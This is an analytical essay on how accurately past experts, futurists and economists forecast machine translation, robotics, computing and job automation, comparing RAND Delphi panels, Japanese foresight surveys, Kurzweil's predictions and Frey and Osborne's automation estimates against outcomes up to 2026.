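Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that accuracy rose over successive rounds in later RAND experiments, which used questions with verifiable answers. Somebody in those groups might already have known something close to the truth. No member of the 1964 panel knew when a computer would translate well, and panelists could learn only what the others thought from the feedback.

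The automation panel did not converge much. On repeated questions, the gap between its quartiles shrank to 73 percent of its original size, compared with 60 to 63 percent for the science, space and weapons panels. Part of the change in the IQ item came from replacing the question. The original asked when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then substituted the IQ test, a far easier milestone, and the median fell to 1995.

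The reasons minority respondents gave are more informative than the median dates. Some respondents expected the IQ machine within twenty years because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Their date for a reasoning machine therefore depended on a forecast about perception, which was also far too early. On medical symptoms, a minority thought automation would take more than twenty years because some symptoms are hard to quantify, and because bacteria and viruses keep changing, so people would have to keep revising the method. They were right about the timing. Hospitals used computers to read heart tracings by the 1980s, but software that could take an ordinary description of symptoms and discuss it usefully came much later.

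In 1974, RAND published a severe criticism of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*. It objected to vague questions and argued that Delphi forecasts were suspect without outside checks on their accuracy. The automation results support both complaints, since the robot item was vague and most of the dates were still far too early after four rounds of questions.

Other Delphi surveys of the period had similar trouble. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how contributors to a 1969 forecast later reviewed their own predictions. The predictions had been over-optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. That survey gives no separate result for AI, so we can't tell from it whether errors about machines were unusual.

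### Why translation took so long

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair if timing is ignored, but translation was the worst miss in the table by horizon ratio. The science panel expected it about eight years after the survey, and it took 51.

The optimism came from a demonstration in January 1954, when researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer to translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen sentences that fit those limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought computers might translate in important areas within three to five years. But the demonstration did not test how hard it would be to add tens of thousands of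 other words, and every new word or rule could interfere with the existing ones.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, explained part of the difficulty in 1960. He imagined a story in which a child finds his toy box and the narrator says the box was in the pen. A reader knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need an enormous store of such knowledge about the world, and that the idea of supplying it was hardly worth discussing. His argument was available to the RAND panels, which gave their dates three years later.

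An advisory committee led by John Pierce of Bell Labs began studying machine translation in 1964, the year of the RAND report. In 1966 it found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and that there was no shortage of human translators. Most American funding then ended. The committee was right about the existing systems, but the loss of funding may have delayed better ones, so some of the RAND panel's error could come from a political decision it had no way to foresee. This probably explains only a small part of the 43-year error, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1970s.

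Work on hand-written rules continued on a smaller scale. The US Air Force adopted a Russian–English system called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission began using a version a few years later. In Canada, the Météo program translated weather bulletins from the late 1970s. It worked well because bulletins have a small vocabulary and a repetitive style, so its task was much closer to the 1954 demonstration than to ordinary translation.

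Around 1990 a group at IBM took a different approach and estimated translations from examples. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence $f$, their program looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest score:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first term measures how plausible the English is on its own, and the second measures how likely someone translating $e$ would be to produce $f$. The program learned both from text, so nobody had to write a rule for each construction. In 2006, Google built its free translation service on descendants of this method. These systems joined short phrases, and the result often conveyed the subject of a text but got the word order and agreement wrong.

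Researchers developed neural translation systems in 2014. These use a single network to convert the whole source sentence into numbers and then produce the translation one word at a time, giving more weight at each step to the source words that matter most for the next word. This lets the network make a verb agree with a distant subject, or use a neighbouring phrase to decide what "pen" means. Neural systems began to win the field's annual contests in 2015, and Google began moving its service to them in late 2016. Google's evaluators found about 60 percent fewer errors on average than with the phrase-based system. Dating the arrival to 2016 instead of 2015 adds one year to the forecast errors in the table.

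The automation panel's phrase "correct grammar" fits this date well, because grammar was the obvious weakness of the older systems and the most visible improvement in neural ones. Neural systems can still produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, so someone who expected a translator as reliable as a good professional would choose a later year and find an even larger error in the forecast.

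The two RAND panels' dates for machine translation also differed by about six years. The automation panel asked for correct grammar and chose about 1978, while the science panel asked only for "automated language translators" and chose about 1972. The different wording or the different panelists may explain the gap. Using the later date lowers the horizon ratio for translation from 6.4 to 3.6, which is still above the minimum of 2.6 for robots. By signed error, however, the automation panel has already missed by more on robots (at least 38 years) than on translation (37 years).

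### How much depends on "widespread use"

Gordon and Helmer asked the panel to date gradual changes from the time when their effect on society "will no longer be negligible". Most people would take "widespread use" to mean a stricter standard, and a respondent could reasonably have followed either. Firschein and colleagues avoided some of this confusion nine years later by asking for separate prototype and commercial dates.

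Three items can be graded consistently on a loose, a middle and a strict standard. The loose standard requires only a working service with real customers, the middle one is Gordon and Helmer's rule, and the strict one requires routine use by most people who need the task done.

| Development | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, forecast for 1972 | 1970 or earlier: 0.8 or less | 1997: 4.1 | 2015: 6.4 |
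| Legal look-up, forecast for 1978 | 1973 or earlier: 0.6 or less | mid-1980s: 1.5 | 1995: 2.2 |
| Robot services, forecast for 1988 | 2001: 1.5 | about 2010: 1.9 | Open: at least 2.6 |

By the loose standard, two of the forecasts were too late. Systran was translating for the Air Force by 1970, and it replaced a cruder machine that was already in service when the panel answered. The legal database Lexis went on sale in 1973, five years before the panel's date, although at first only large firms and government offices could afford it. Only the robot forecast was too early, since robot vacuum cleaners first went on general sale in 2001.

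The middle standard reverses the order of translation and robots. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a version of Systran on the web, where anyone could translate a page for free. The translations were poor, but millions of people used them, so their effect was no longer negligible. By about 2010 people had bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners, which arguably meets the same standard for housework, though not for refuse or sewers. On these dates, translation has a ratio of 4.1, or 2.4 with the automation panel's date, and robots have a ratio of 1.9.

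The loose standard seems the least faithful to what the panel meant. It counts a translator as soon as a customer accepts its output, which is hard to reconcile with the words "correct grammar" and would mean the science panel was forecasting something the Air Force already had. By either of the other standards, the translation forecast was further off by ratio, and the panel's poor forecasts can't be explained by a particular weakness in predicting physical work.

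This ranking may change because the robot forecast is still unresolved. If household and refuse robots are still not in widespread use in 2051, their ratio will exceed the 3.6 that translation has on the automation panel's date. It will exceed the science panel's 6.4 only if they are still not in widespread use in 2117.

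## Were forecasts about computers and robots worse than forecasts about other technologies?

Several researchers have graded long lists of forecasts about many technologies by a single standard, and forecasts about computers generally did better than the rest. The evidence on robots is thinner, but it doesn't show that forecasts about them did worse. The RAND panel expected nearly every kind of automation too early, but this doesn't show that machines are unusually hard to forecast, because forecasters of the 1960s were also wrong about other technologies. They expected people to hibernate for months and engineers to mine with nuclear explosives.

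### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true received a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while a 3 meant the forecast might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

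About 45 percent of the forecasts were accurate by this rule. Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener probably expected about twice as many to be accurate. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They may have expected less than 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true, but they then listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83 percent, so they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely.

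Albright also sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence and aerospace. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate. In every other field, about half or fewer were. The four best-rated forecasts included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation.

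Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had steady trends of rising capability and falling costs in 1967, so a forecaster could do well by assuming they would continue. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped sustain the trends. This explanation seems right, but nine fields are too few to test it properly.

His 80 percent measures only whether innovations had arrived by 2000, so one from 1975 counted as much as one from 1999. That is fair to Kahn and Wiener, who expected most of the list "long before" 2000, but it doesn't show whether forecasts were too early or too late, or by how much. Mullins (2018) did test the timing in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, the grading study that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Under the 30 percent rule described earlier, a 1967 forecast about 2000 succeeds if the event came between 1990 and 2010.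 Her team could verify 32 of the Kahn and Wiener forecasts, and 12 of those passed.

### The thinking machines and robots on the list

Most of the computing forecasts were about storing, sending and finding information, but a few items on the list come closer to AI or robotics. The verdicts below are judgement calls, not ratings by Albright's panel.

| Kahn and Wiener's item | Position in 2000 |
|---|---|
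| Extensive use of robots and of machines "slaved" to people | True in factories, and of remote-controlled machines in nuclear plants and under the sea |
| General use of automation in management and production | Largely true |
| Automated or more mechanised housekeeping | True only if "more mechanised" is enough |
| Computers that help with translation, teaching, diagnosis and design, and to some degree collaborate intellectually | True for design, poor for translation and diagnosis |
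| Home computers that run the household and communicate with the outside world | True for communication, mostly false for running the household |

These items are worded so loosely that most could come true without a robot that could tidy a room or a computer that could understand a paragraph. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on their less likely list, along with automated highways. They gave each even odds of arriving by 2000, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability between 17 and 83 percent. Neither arrived, but this forecast was much more cautious than Simon's. Because both were on the less likely list, Albright's good score for computing leaves out the two hardest machine forecasts in the book.

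The RAND panel's automation forecasts split in much the same way. Of the ten developments graded earlier, four had arrived by 2000: air traffic control, direct links between shops and banks, automated libraries and legal look-up. All four involve tracking or retrieving information. The other six needed a machine to understand something, make a judgement, handle objects or drive.

RAND's experts were about as bad at forecasting other subjects as they were at forecasting automation. By Mullins's timing rule, only one or two of those ten automation forecasts succeeded. Across the whole RAND report, which also covered science, space, population and weapons, 10 or 11 of the 61 forecasts she verified succeeded (her tables differ by one). Ten automation forecasts are too few for a precise comparison.

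### What the defence studies found about robots

Fye and colleagues graded technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense and found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than those about other technologies. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that experts are generally too optimistic about robots. They could not explain the difference from their data.

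The first round of this work covered 310 verified forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the extension that Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, completed in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents from government, industry, universities and other public sources. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team found enough evidence to judge 1,055. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than those about other technologies.

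Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including the forecasting method, the time horizon, the technology area and how mature the technology was. They found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually, but experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Simon's forecast about chess fits this pattern fairly well.

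The better score for computers and robots could be partly chance, because technology area was not a significant influence overall. New Space Economy suggests that these technologies have longer records of measurements, which makes their trends easier to extend. This explanation, which is close to Albright's, fits computers better than robots, because processor speed had a long and regular record while robot skills such as folding a shirt had no comparable index.

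Fye and colleagues removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead from their sample as outliers, according to Kott and Perconti's review of earlier work. This would have excluded the RAND panel's forecast of robots for housework and refuse, which was for about 24 years ahead. The sample was therefore better suited to forecasts of the next military drone or factory arm than to forecasts of a general household robot. The need to verify outcomes may also have favoured computing forecasts, since it is easier to look up a chip's speed than to establish whether robots were doing a job reliably.

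So the results count against the idea that experts always expect robots too soon, though they are much weaker evidence about general-purpose robots. They also don't rule out a tendency to expect robots too soon, because forecasts about robots could be more accurate than forecasts about materials and still mostly give dates that are too early.

Loosely worded forecasts may also help explain the finding that technology forecasts in general are as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins found the same even split in her later study of forecasts ten or more years ahead, but some of the errors on the late side come from loose wording rather than pessimism about technology. For example, the panel in the RAND report expected soldiers to have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, so the forecast counts as 42 years too late, though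 the panel presumably had something newer in mind. If there are enough of these errors, carefully worded forecasts may tend to be too early even when the full sample looks balanced.

Her study also covered subjects outside technology. By the same timing rule, 37 percent of technology forecasts and 41 percent of demographic forecasts succeeded. Only the economic forecasts were unusually bad, with 18 percent succeeding.

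Kott and Perconti used their 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 to compare forecasts about information with forecasts about physical effects. On their accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the 38 statements on sensing, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If a mark of 0.5 or more counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. This difference is statistically significant, even if a mark of exactly 0.5 counts as wrong.

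"Physical" here mostly means technologies such as lasers, electromagnetic guns and armour. The forecasts about robots on the list scored well. Seven of the nine experts who marked a forecast of robotic ground vehicles for scouting gave it full credit, and the other two gave it 0.7 and 0.3. But full credit did not require wide use, and a scouting vehicle can be useful even when a person steers it remotely. The physical forecasts that went wrong were often about power and energy, which have little to do with whether a robot can see or grasp.

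### Japan's surveys

The largest record comes from Japan, whose government has held a national Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) graded the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics, some of them repeats. Twelve expert panels marked each topic as fully, partly or not realised. About 70 percent had been at least partly realised.

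Much of that 70 percent consists of topics that were only partly realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Tokyo research institute 未来工学研究所, reports how many topics had been realised about 20 years after each survey. For the first survey, 28 percent were fully realised and 36 percent partly. For the fifth, held around 1991, only 10 percent were fully realised and 58 percent partly. Over time the surveys included more basic science, which may have made the topics harder to complete. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reports that about 70 percent of 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, were also at least partly realised.

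The results by field resemble Albright's. Yokoo reports that information and communication technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly. Health, life science and the environment scored well once partial successes counted. Failed forecasts about information technology were more likely than those in other fields to have failed because something better came along. For example, ISDN, an international telephone and data network, was expected to reach almost every country but didn't, because other networks made it unnecessary. The first five surveys had no separate field for robotics, so they don't show whether forecasts about robots were worse than those about computers.

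NISTEP did not compare forecast years with actual years, because for many topics nobody could determine the year of arrival. The direction of the errors is therefore mostly unknown, but Yokoo gives some examples. The experts kept postponing a traffic control system for large cities, naming 1983 in the first survey and then 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003, which was always between 11 and 19 years away. People often complain that AI forecasts are postponed like this, but it happened in medicine too. The experts expected a way to stop cancers from spreading by 1993 in the second survey, and by 2007 or 2011 in the fifth.

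Some breakthroughs came much earlier than experts expected. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected researchers to be able to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. A Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so the signed error was −18 years. Of the 46 life science topics that experts in the fifth survey expected to be realised after 2010, graders found 29 at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were realised earlier than expected. Yokoo concludes that Delphi surveys handle sudden advances badly because the median hides the few respondents who foresee them.

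One of the supposedly early arrivals was in AI. The fifth survey forecast technology that mimics the brain's thought process for 2017, and the graders counted it as partly realised in 2009. It is hard to identify a 2009 system that justifies this grade. Neural networks did not begin to dominate image recognition until 2012, and language models that reason in words came a decade later. A stricter grader might date the technology to the 2020s, or might reject language models too because they don't work much like brains. Depending on the grader, the forecast date could be eight years too late, several years too early or not yet possible to judge.

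Two software forecasts, however, failed. In 1977 the experts expected programming by voice to become practical in 1996, and the graders of 2009 attributed the failure to low demand. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI model and have it write the code, so by a generous reading this forecast came true almost 30 years late. In the fifth survey, the experts expected developers to produce large programs quickly and without errors by 2009, and the graders attributed that failure to technical difficulty. Japan's information technology forecasts still did well on average, although some of those on the hardest topics did badly.

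### Kurzweil and other futurists

Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on a steady trend in computing, but independent graders found many of them wrong. Kurzweil, an American inventor, built his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on the exponential growth of computing power and included detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. He credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on a longer list. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares several independent gradings of the predictions for 2009 and concludes that he can't claim an accuracy above 50 percent. The harshest group of graders marked 30 percent as true and 57 percent as false.

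The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of them, and on average marked about 24 percent as true or weakly true, marked 65 percent as false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. Every grader rejected five predictions outright, all about virtual reality, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing artificial touch. The two most accurate predictions, neither of which required a machine to do anything new, were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

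Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86 percent accuracy for a list of his predictions, but the programmer Dan Luu graded the same list and got 7 percent. The gap probably reflects the graders' standards as much as Kurzweil's record. Luu says the predictions failed because Kurzweil assumed that exponential growth would continue in almost every area and often exaggerated how fast things were growing. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human lifespans every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up.

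Kurzweil had trouble forecasting computing itself. He predicted that growth would accelerate, although Luu recalls that chip engineers around 2000 already expected the speed gains from shrinking transistors to weaken. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends still seems good, but it works best for forecasting whatever is following the trend. Cheaper computing makes a better virtual world possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can build convincing artificial touch or that people will want it.

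Kurzweil's score was not unusually low among the forecasters Luu graded. Michio Kaku, a physicist who writes popular science, scored 3 percent, and the futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent, which Luu attributes to deep knowledge of the industry he was forecasting. But Luu chose Yegge because he remembered Yegge's record as good, so this isn't a fair test of insiders against futurists. *The track record of futurists seems fine* rates Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein more favorably. It relies on a systematic search through about a third of their nonfiction, which avoids choosing only the predictions people remember.

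Few of these gradings give separate results for machine skills, but some of Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 are specific enough to compare. He expected reliable household robots to be everywhere by 2019. They still are not in 2026, so the signed error is at least +7 and the horizon ratio at least 1.35. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In a five-minute version in 2025, judges took a language model for the human more often than they chose the real person. If that counts, his date was four years too late, with a ratio of about 0.87. The rules of a bet he later made on the question require hours of conversation, and by that standard the forecast is still undecided.

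This looks like the hypothesised pattern, with the physical skill expected too early and the symbolic one too late, but Kurzweil's language forecasts missed in both directions. He also expected people to create most of their text by dictation in 2009, and they still don't. He expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by the same year, but useful ones arrived only in the mid-2010s. The dictation forecast has a minimum ratio of 2.7, twice that of the robots. Deployment partly explains that miss, since speech recognition became very accurate and many people went on typing.

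## Which kinds of work did economists think machines could not do?

Most of the forecasts so far are about what a machine would do by a certain year. Labour economists usually asked instead what work would be left for people. They seldom gave a date, but they ranked kinds of work by how hard each is for machines, and readers can compare that ranking with what machines now do.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

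Autor, Levy and Murnane produced the most influential ranking in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in bookkeeping or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver, for example, can't fully explain to a programmer how she drives. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

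Their main aim was to explain the past. In American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that work shifted from routine to non-routine tasks from the 1970s onwards, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model of production was simple:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour, $C$ is computer equipment, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Because $C$ is added to $L_R$, a computer can replace routine labour one for one. It can't replace non-routine labour and only makes it more productive. This limit is an assumption that serves as a forecast about capability, so the equation stays accurate only as long as computers can't do the tasks listed as non-routine.

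| Type of task | Examples from 2003 | Expected effect of computers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information work | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace people | Machines do most of it |
| Non-routine information work | Diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, forming hypotheses | Make people more productive | Machines do a good deal of it, often with a person checking |
| Routine manual work | Repetitive assembly, picking and sorting | Replace people | Machines do much of the assembly but only some of the picking |
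| Non-routine manual work | Truck driving, cleaning buildings | Little effect | Machines do some driving and little cleaning |

The largest error was about non-routine information work. Autor and colleagues had allowed for change, writing that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. They noted in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had played little part so far, which was accurate in 2003. Neural networks later removed the need for explicit rules, even for reading handwriting.

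Economists arguably overestimated machines' ability to pick items. Picking is routine if the objects are identical and always in the same place, but much less so if a robot has to take assorted goods out of a crowded bin. In 2025, Amazon said that its new warehouse arm, which has a sense of touch, could handle about three quarters of the types of items the company stocks.

### The left turn across traffic

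In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) used the framework to recommend what schools should teach. They expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep moving in the same direction, making it more valuable to be able to solve problems that have no standard solution and to communicate in order to persuade or explain. They also thought that Simon's 1960 essay, in which he predicted that machines would match human workers within twenty years, deserved a prize for foretelling the future because it predicted a shift towards face-to-face service jobs.

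Their best-known example is a driver turning left against oncoming traffic. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what the driver does. Google announced its self-driving cars six years later, and driverless taxis now make this turn every day in several American cities.

Levy and Murnane were more careful than people often suggest when they use this example to show that experts underestimate machines. In a longer passage quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they said that putting a driver's knowledge into software was "at present" enormously difficult, except in highly structured situations. That was true in 2004, and nobody has discovered the full set of rules since. But they didn't foresee that engineers could do without those rules by giving cars detailed maps and software that learned from examples.

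In *Dancing with Robots* (2013), Levy and Murnane took account of software that learns statistical patterns from past cases, but they still thought computers lacked common sense. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street brakes because a child may follow it, while a computer might detect only a small, harmless object. When someone asked Apple's assistant Siri whether a dog could jump over a house, it offered a list of kennels. They also classed writing a convincing legal brief, repairing cars and moving furniture into a flat as human work.

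Chatbots now answer the question about the dog easily. They also draft legal briefs, although lawyers have to check them for invented cases. The economists were more accurate about physical work, since people still carry the furniture. In both 2004 and 2013, Levy and Murnane mentioned a small child who crosses a crowded room to take an apple from a bowl. Robots have fetched snacks in test kitchens since about 2022, but crossing a room full of moving people is much harder.

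### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Two months after *Dancing with Robots*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) reached a very different conclusion in *The Future of Employment*. They argued that with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that avoided three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They kept the equation above but changed its terms, so that only work involving a bottleneck was safe from computers.

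They first labelled 70 occupations with help from machine learning researchers, choosing those they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and a 0 to the other 33, including doctors, plumbers and waiters.

They then described each occupation with nine scores from O\*NET, a database of job requirements developed for the US Department of Labor. Three measure dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two measure originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and four measure social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. Screwing in a light bulb scores low on manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery scores high.

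A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier looked for a pattern connecting the scores with the labels. It estimates a number $f$ for each occupation, which is higher if the occupation's scores resemble those of occupations with a 1, and turns it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An $f$ of 0 gives 50 percent and an $f$ of 3 gives about 95 percent. To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the one labelled 1 higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine scores. But the labels were the researchers' own opinions, and there were no outcomes yet to check them against, so the test couldn't show whether they were right.

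Finally, Frey and Osborne applied the model to 702 occupations and classed those with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of American employment. Frey and Osborne meant that machines could potentially do these jobs after "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". If it is two decades, the forecast period runs until 2033. They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take, though people often repeat the figure as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs will disappear.

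The model's results sometimes contradicted the labels. Waiters were labelled 0, meaning not automatable, yet the model gave them a 0.94 probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne expected the model to correct mistaken labels, but in this case the original label looks more accurate.

Frey and Osborne's written forecast for programming also differed from their model's estimate, and proved much more accurate. They wrote that much of software engineering might soon be open to automation, and that programs that learned to write code would probably surpass human programmers eventually. Their model gave software application developers only a 0.042 probability of automation.

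### The three bottlenecks in 2026

Frey and Osborne thought that perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. At the time, robots struggled with cluttered rooms and irregular objects, and with recovering after they dropped something. Perception has improved a lot since then, and software now identifies objects in cluttered photographs very well. Manipulation has improved more slowly. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before, but the robot sometimes failed. People still do most cooking, cleaning and building work, so the forecast about manipulation has been right so far.

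Their probabilities of automation don't reflect it, however. Restaurant cooks got 0.96, refuse collectors 0.93 and roofers 0.90. High-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with average scores of 36 and 22. The low-risk occupations stood out for originality and social skill instead. A month earlier, *How Computers Are Transforming American Jobs* (Levy and Murnane, 2013) had listed food preparation, cleaning and personal care as easy for people and hard for computers, which has so far been the better forecast.

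On creative intelligence, Frey and Osborne argued that a program can easily produce something new, but that it is hard to state what makes the result good. They therefore thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades". Language models avoided this problem by learning from good examples and people's ratings, so nobody had to state what makes a work good. In a 2025 experiment, trained writers and AI models wrote short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors, and expert readers compared them without knowing which were AI-written. The readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passages after researchers had trained a model on an author's complete works.

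Imitating an author is a limited kind of creativity. Frey told Fortune (2023) that "Shakespeare already existed", and that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs". This objection is reasonable for fiction but weak for mathematics, where a proof is either new and correct or it isn't. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation, yet AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. Mathematicians also teach and decide which problems are worth working on, so the whole job may still be safer from automation than its hardest task. But the forecast that creativity would be a bottleneck was far too pessimistic about what machines could do.

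Machines now show some kinds of social intelligence but not others. In 2013, Frey and Osborne pointed to an annual Turing test contest in which chat programs kept failing to convince the judges that they were human. By 2025, a language model had passed a five-minute Turing test. The same year, Swiss researchers gave six language models five standard tests of emotional understanding, and the models averaged 81 percent, against 56 percent for people. In another experiment, 900 people debated online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64 percent of the debates that didn't end in a tie.

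All of these tests used text. A nurse who calms a frightened patient while helping him out of bed needs social and physical skills, and machines are far from having both. The O\*NET score for "assisting and caring for others" combines the two, which may be why Frey and Osborne didn't separate them.

### Rankings made after language models

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues rated occupations again. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time needed to do it by at least half without lowering quality. Their rankings differ sharply from the earlier ones for some occupations.

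| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Share of tasks exposed in the 2023 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 100% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 100% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | 100% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | None |
| Stonemasons | 0.89 | None |
| Short-order cooks | 0.94 | None |

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. The 2023 ratings cover only language models, so the zero for dishwashers doesn't measure what robots can do. An exposed task may also still need a person, who finishes it sooner. The ratings are also judgements, made partly by people and partly by GPT-4, but they are still good evidence that the expected order had changed. Frey and Osborne had treated their probabilities as a rough timeline, expecting transport, office and factory work to be automated first and creative and social work last, but writing turned out to be among the first.

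Frey and Osborne reconsidered their forecast in 2023. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), an Oxford announcement of their new paper, Frey says that if people can do a task remotely, machines can potentially do it too. He expected people to keep handling long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person. The paper found creative jobs less prone to automation, although more competition might lower creative workers' pay. Osborne argued that mistakes do too much harm in tasks such as driving, so generative AI would be used first in customer service and warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings.

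The distinction between remote and in-person work improves on the 2013 categories because machines' progress in social intelligence has differed between the two. The view of creative work has proved less accurate. Frey also expected the 2013 bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs". This condition makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, since any machine that overcame a bottleneck could count as a major breakthrough.

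### What happened to the jobs at risk

Several researchers have checked whether the occupations that seemed most vulnerable lost jobs. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Handel (2022) found little evidence of dramatic trends in US government data and projections. The newsletter article *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that he looked at 11 occupations between 2008 and 2018, and that employment rose in many of those under threat. This period ended only five years after Frey and Osborne's paper, before capable language models existed.

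In a 2021 OECD study of 21 countries, employment grew from 2012 to 2019 even in the occupations at high risk of automation, by about 6 percent, compared with 18 percent in those at low risk. But in 2025, Stanford economists found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this.

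None of these studies is a good test of what machines can do. Employment depends on whether machines are used, so a job can survive long after a machine could do it. A machine may also take over only part of a job. Levy and Murnane divide washing up into six tasks, from clearing the table to putting the plates away, and a dishwasher does four of them. If machines make a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment rises.

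Falling employment is also ambiguous. Levy and Murnane describe a repairman who came to fix an ice-maker in 2003 and apologised because his work order had no street address. He blamed a call centre that had just moved from India to Costa Rica, but speech recognition software had taken the call. In 1990, an American operator would have taken it. Her job would have been lost whether the call went to Costa Rica or to software, so a count of American operators could not have shown whether a machine had learned to do the work.

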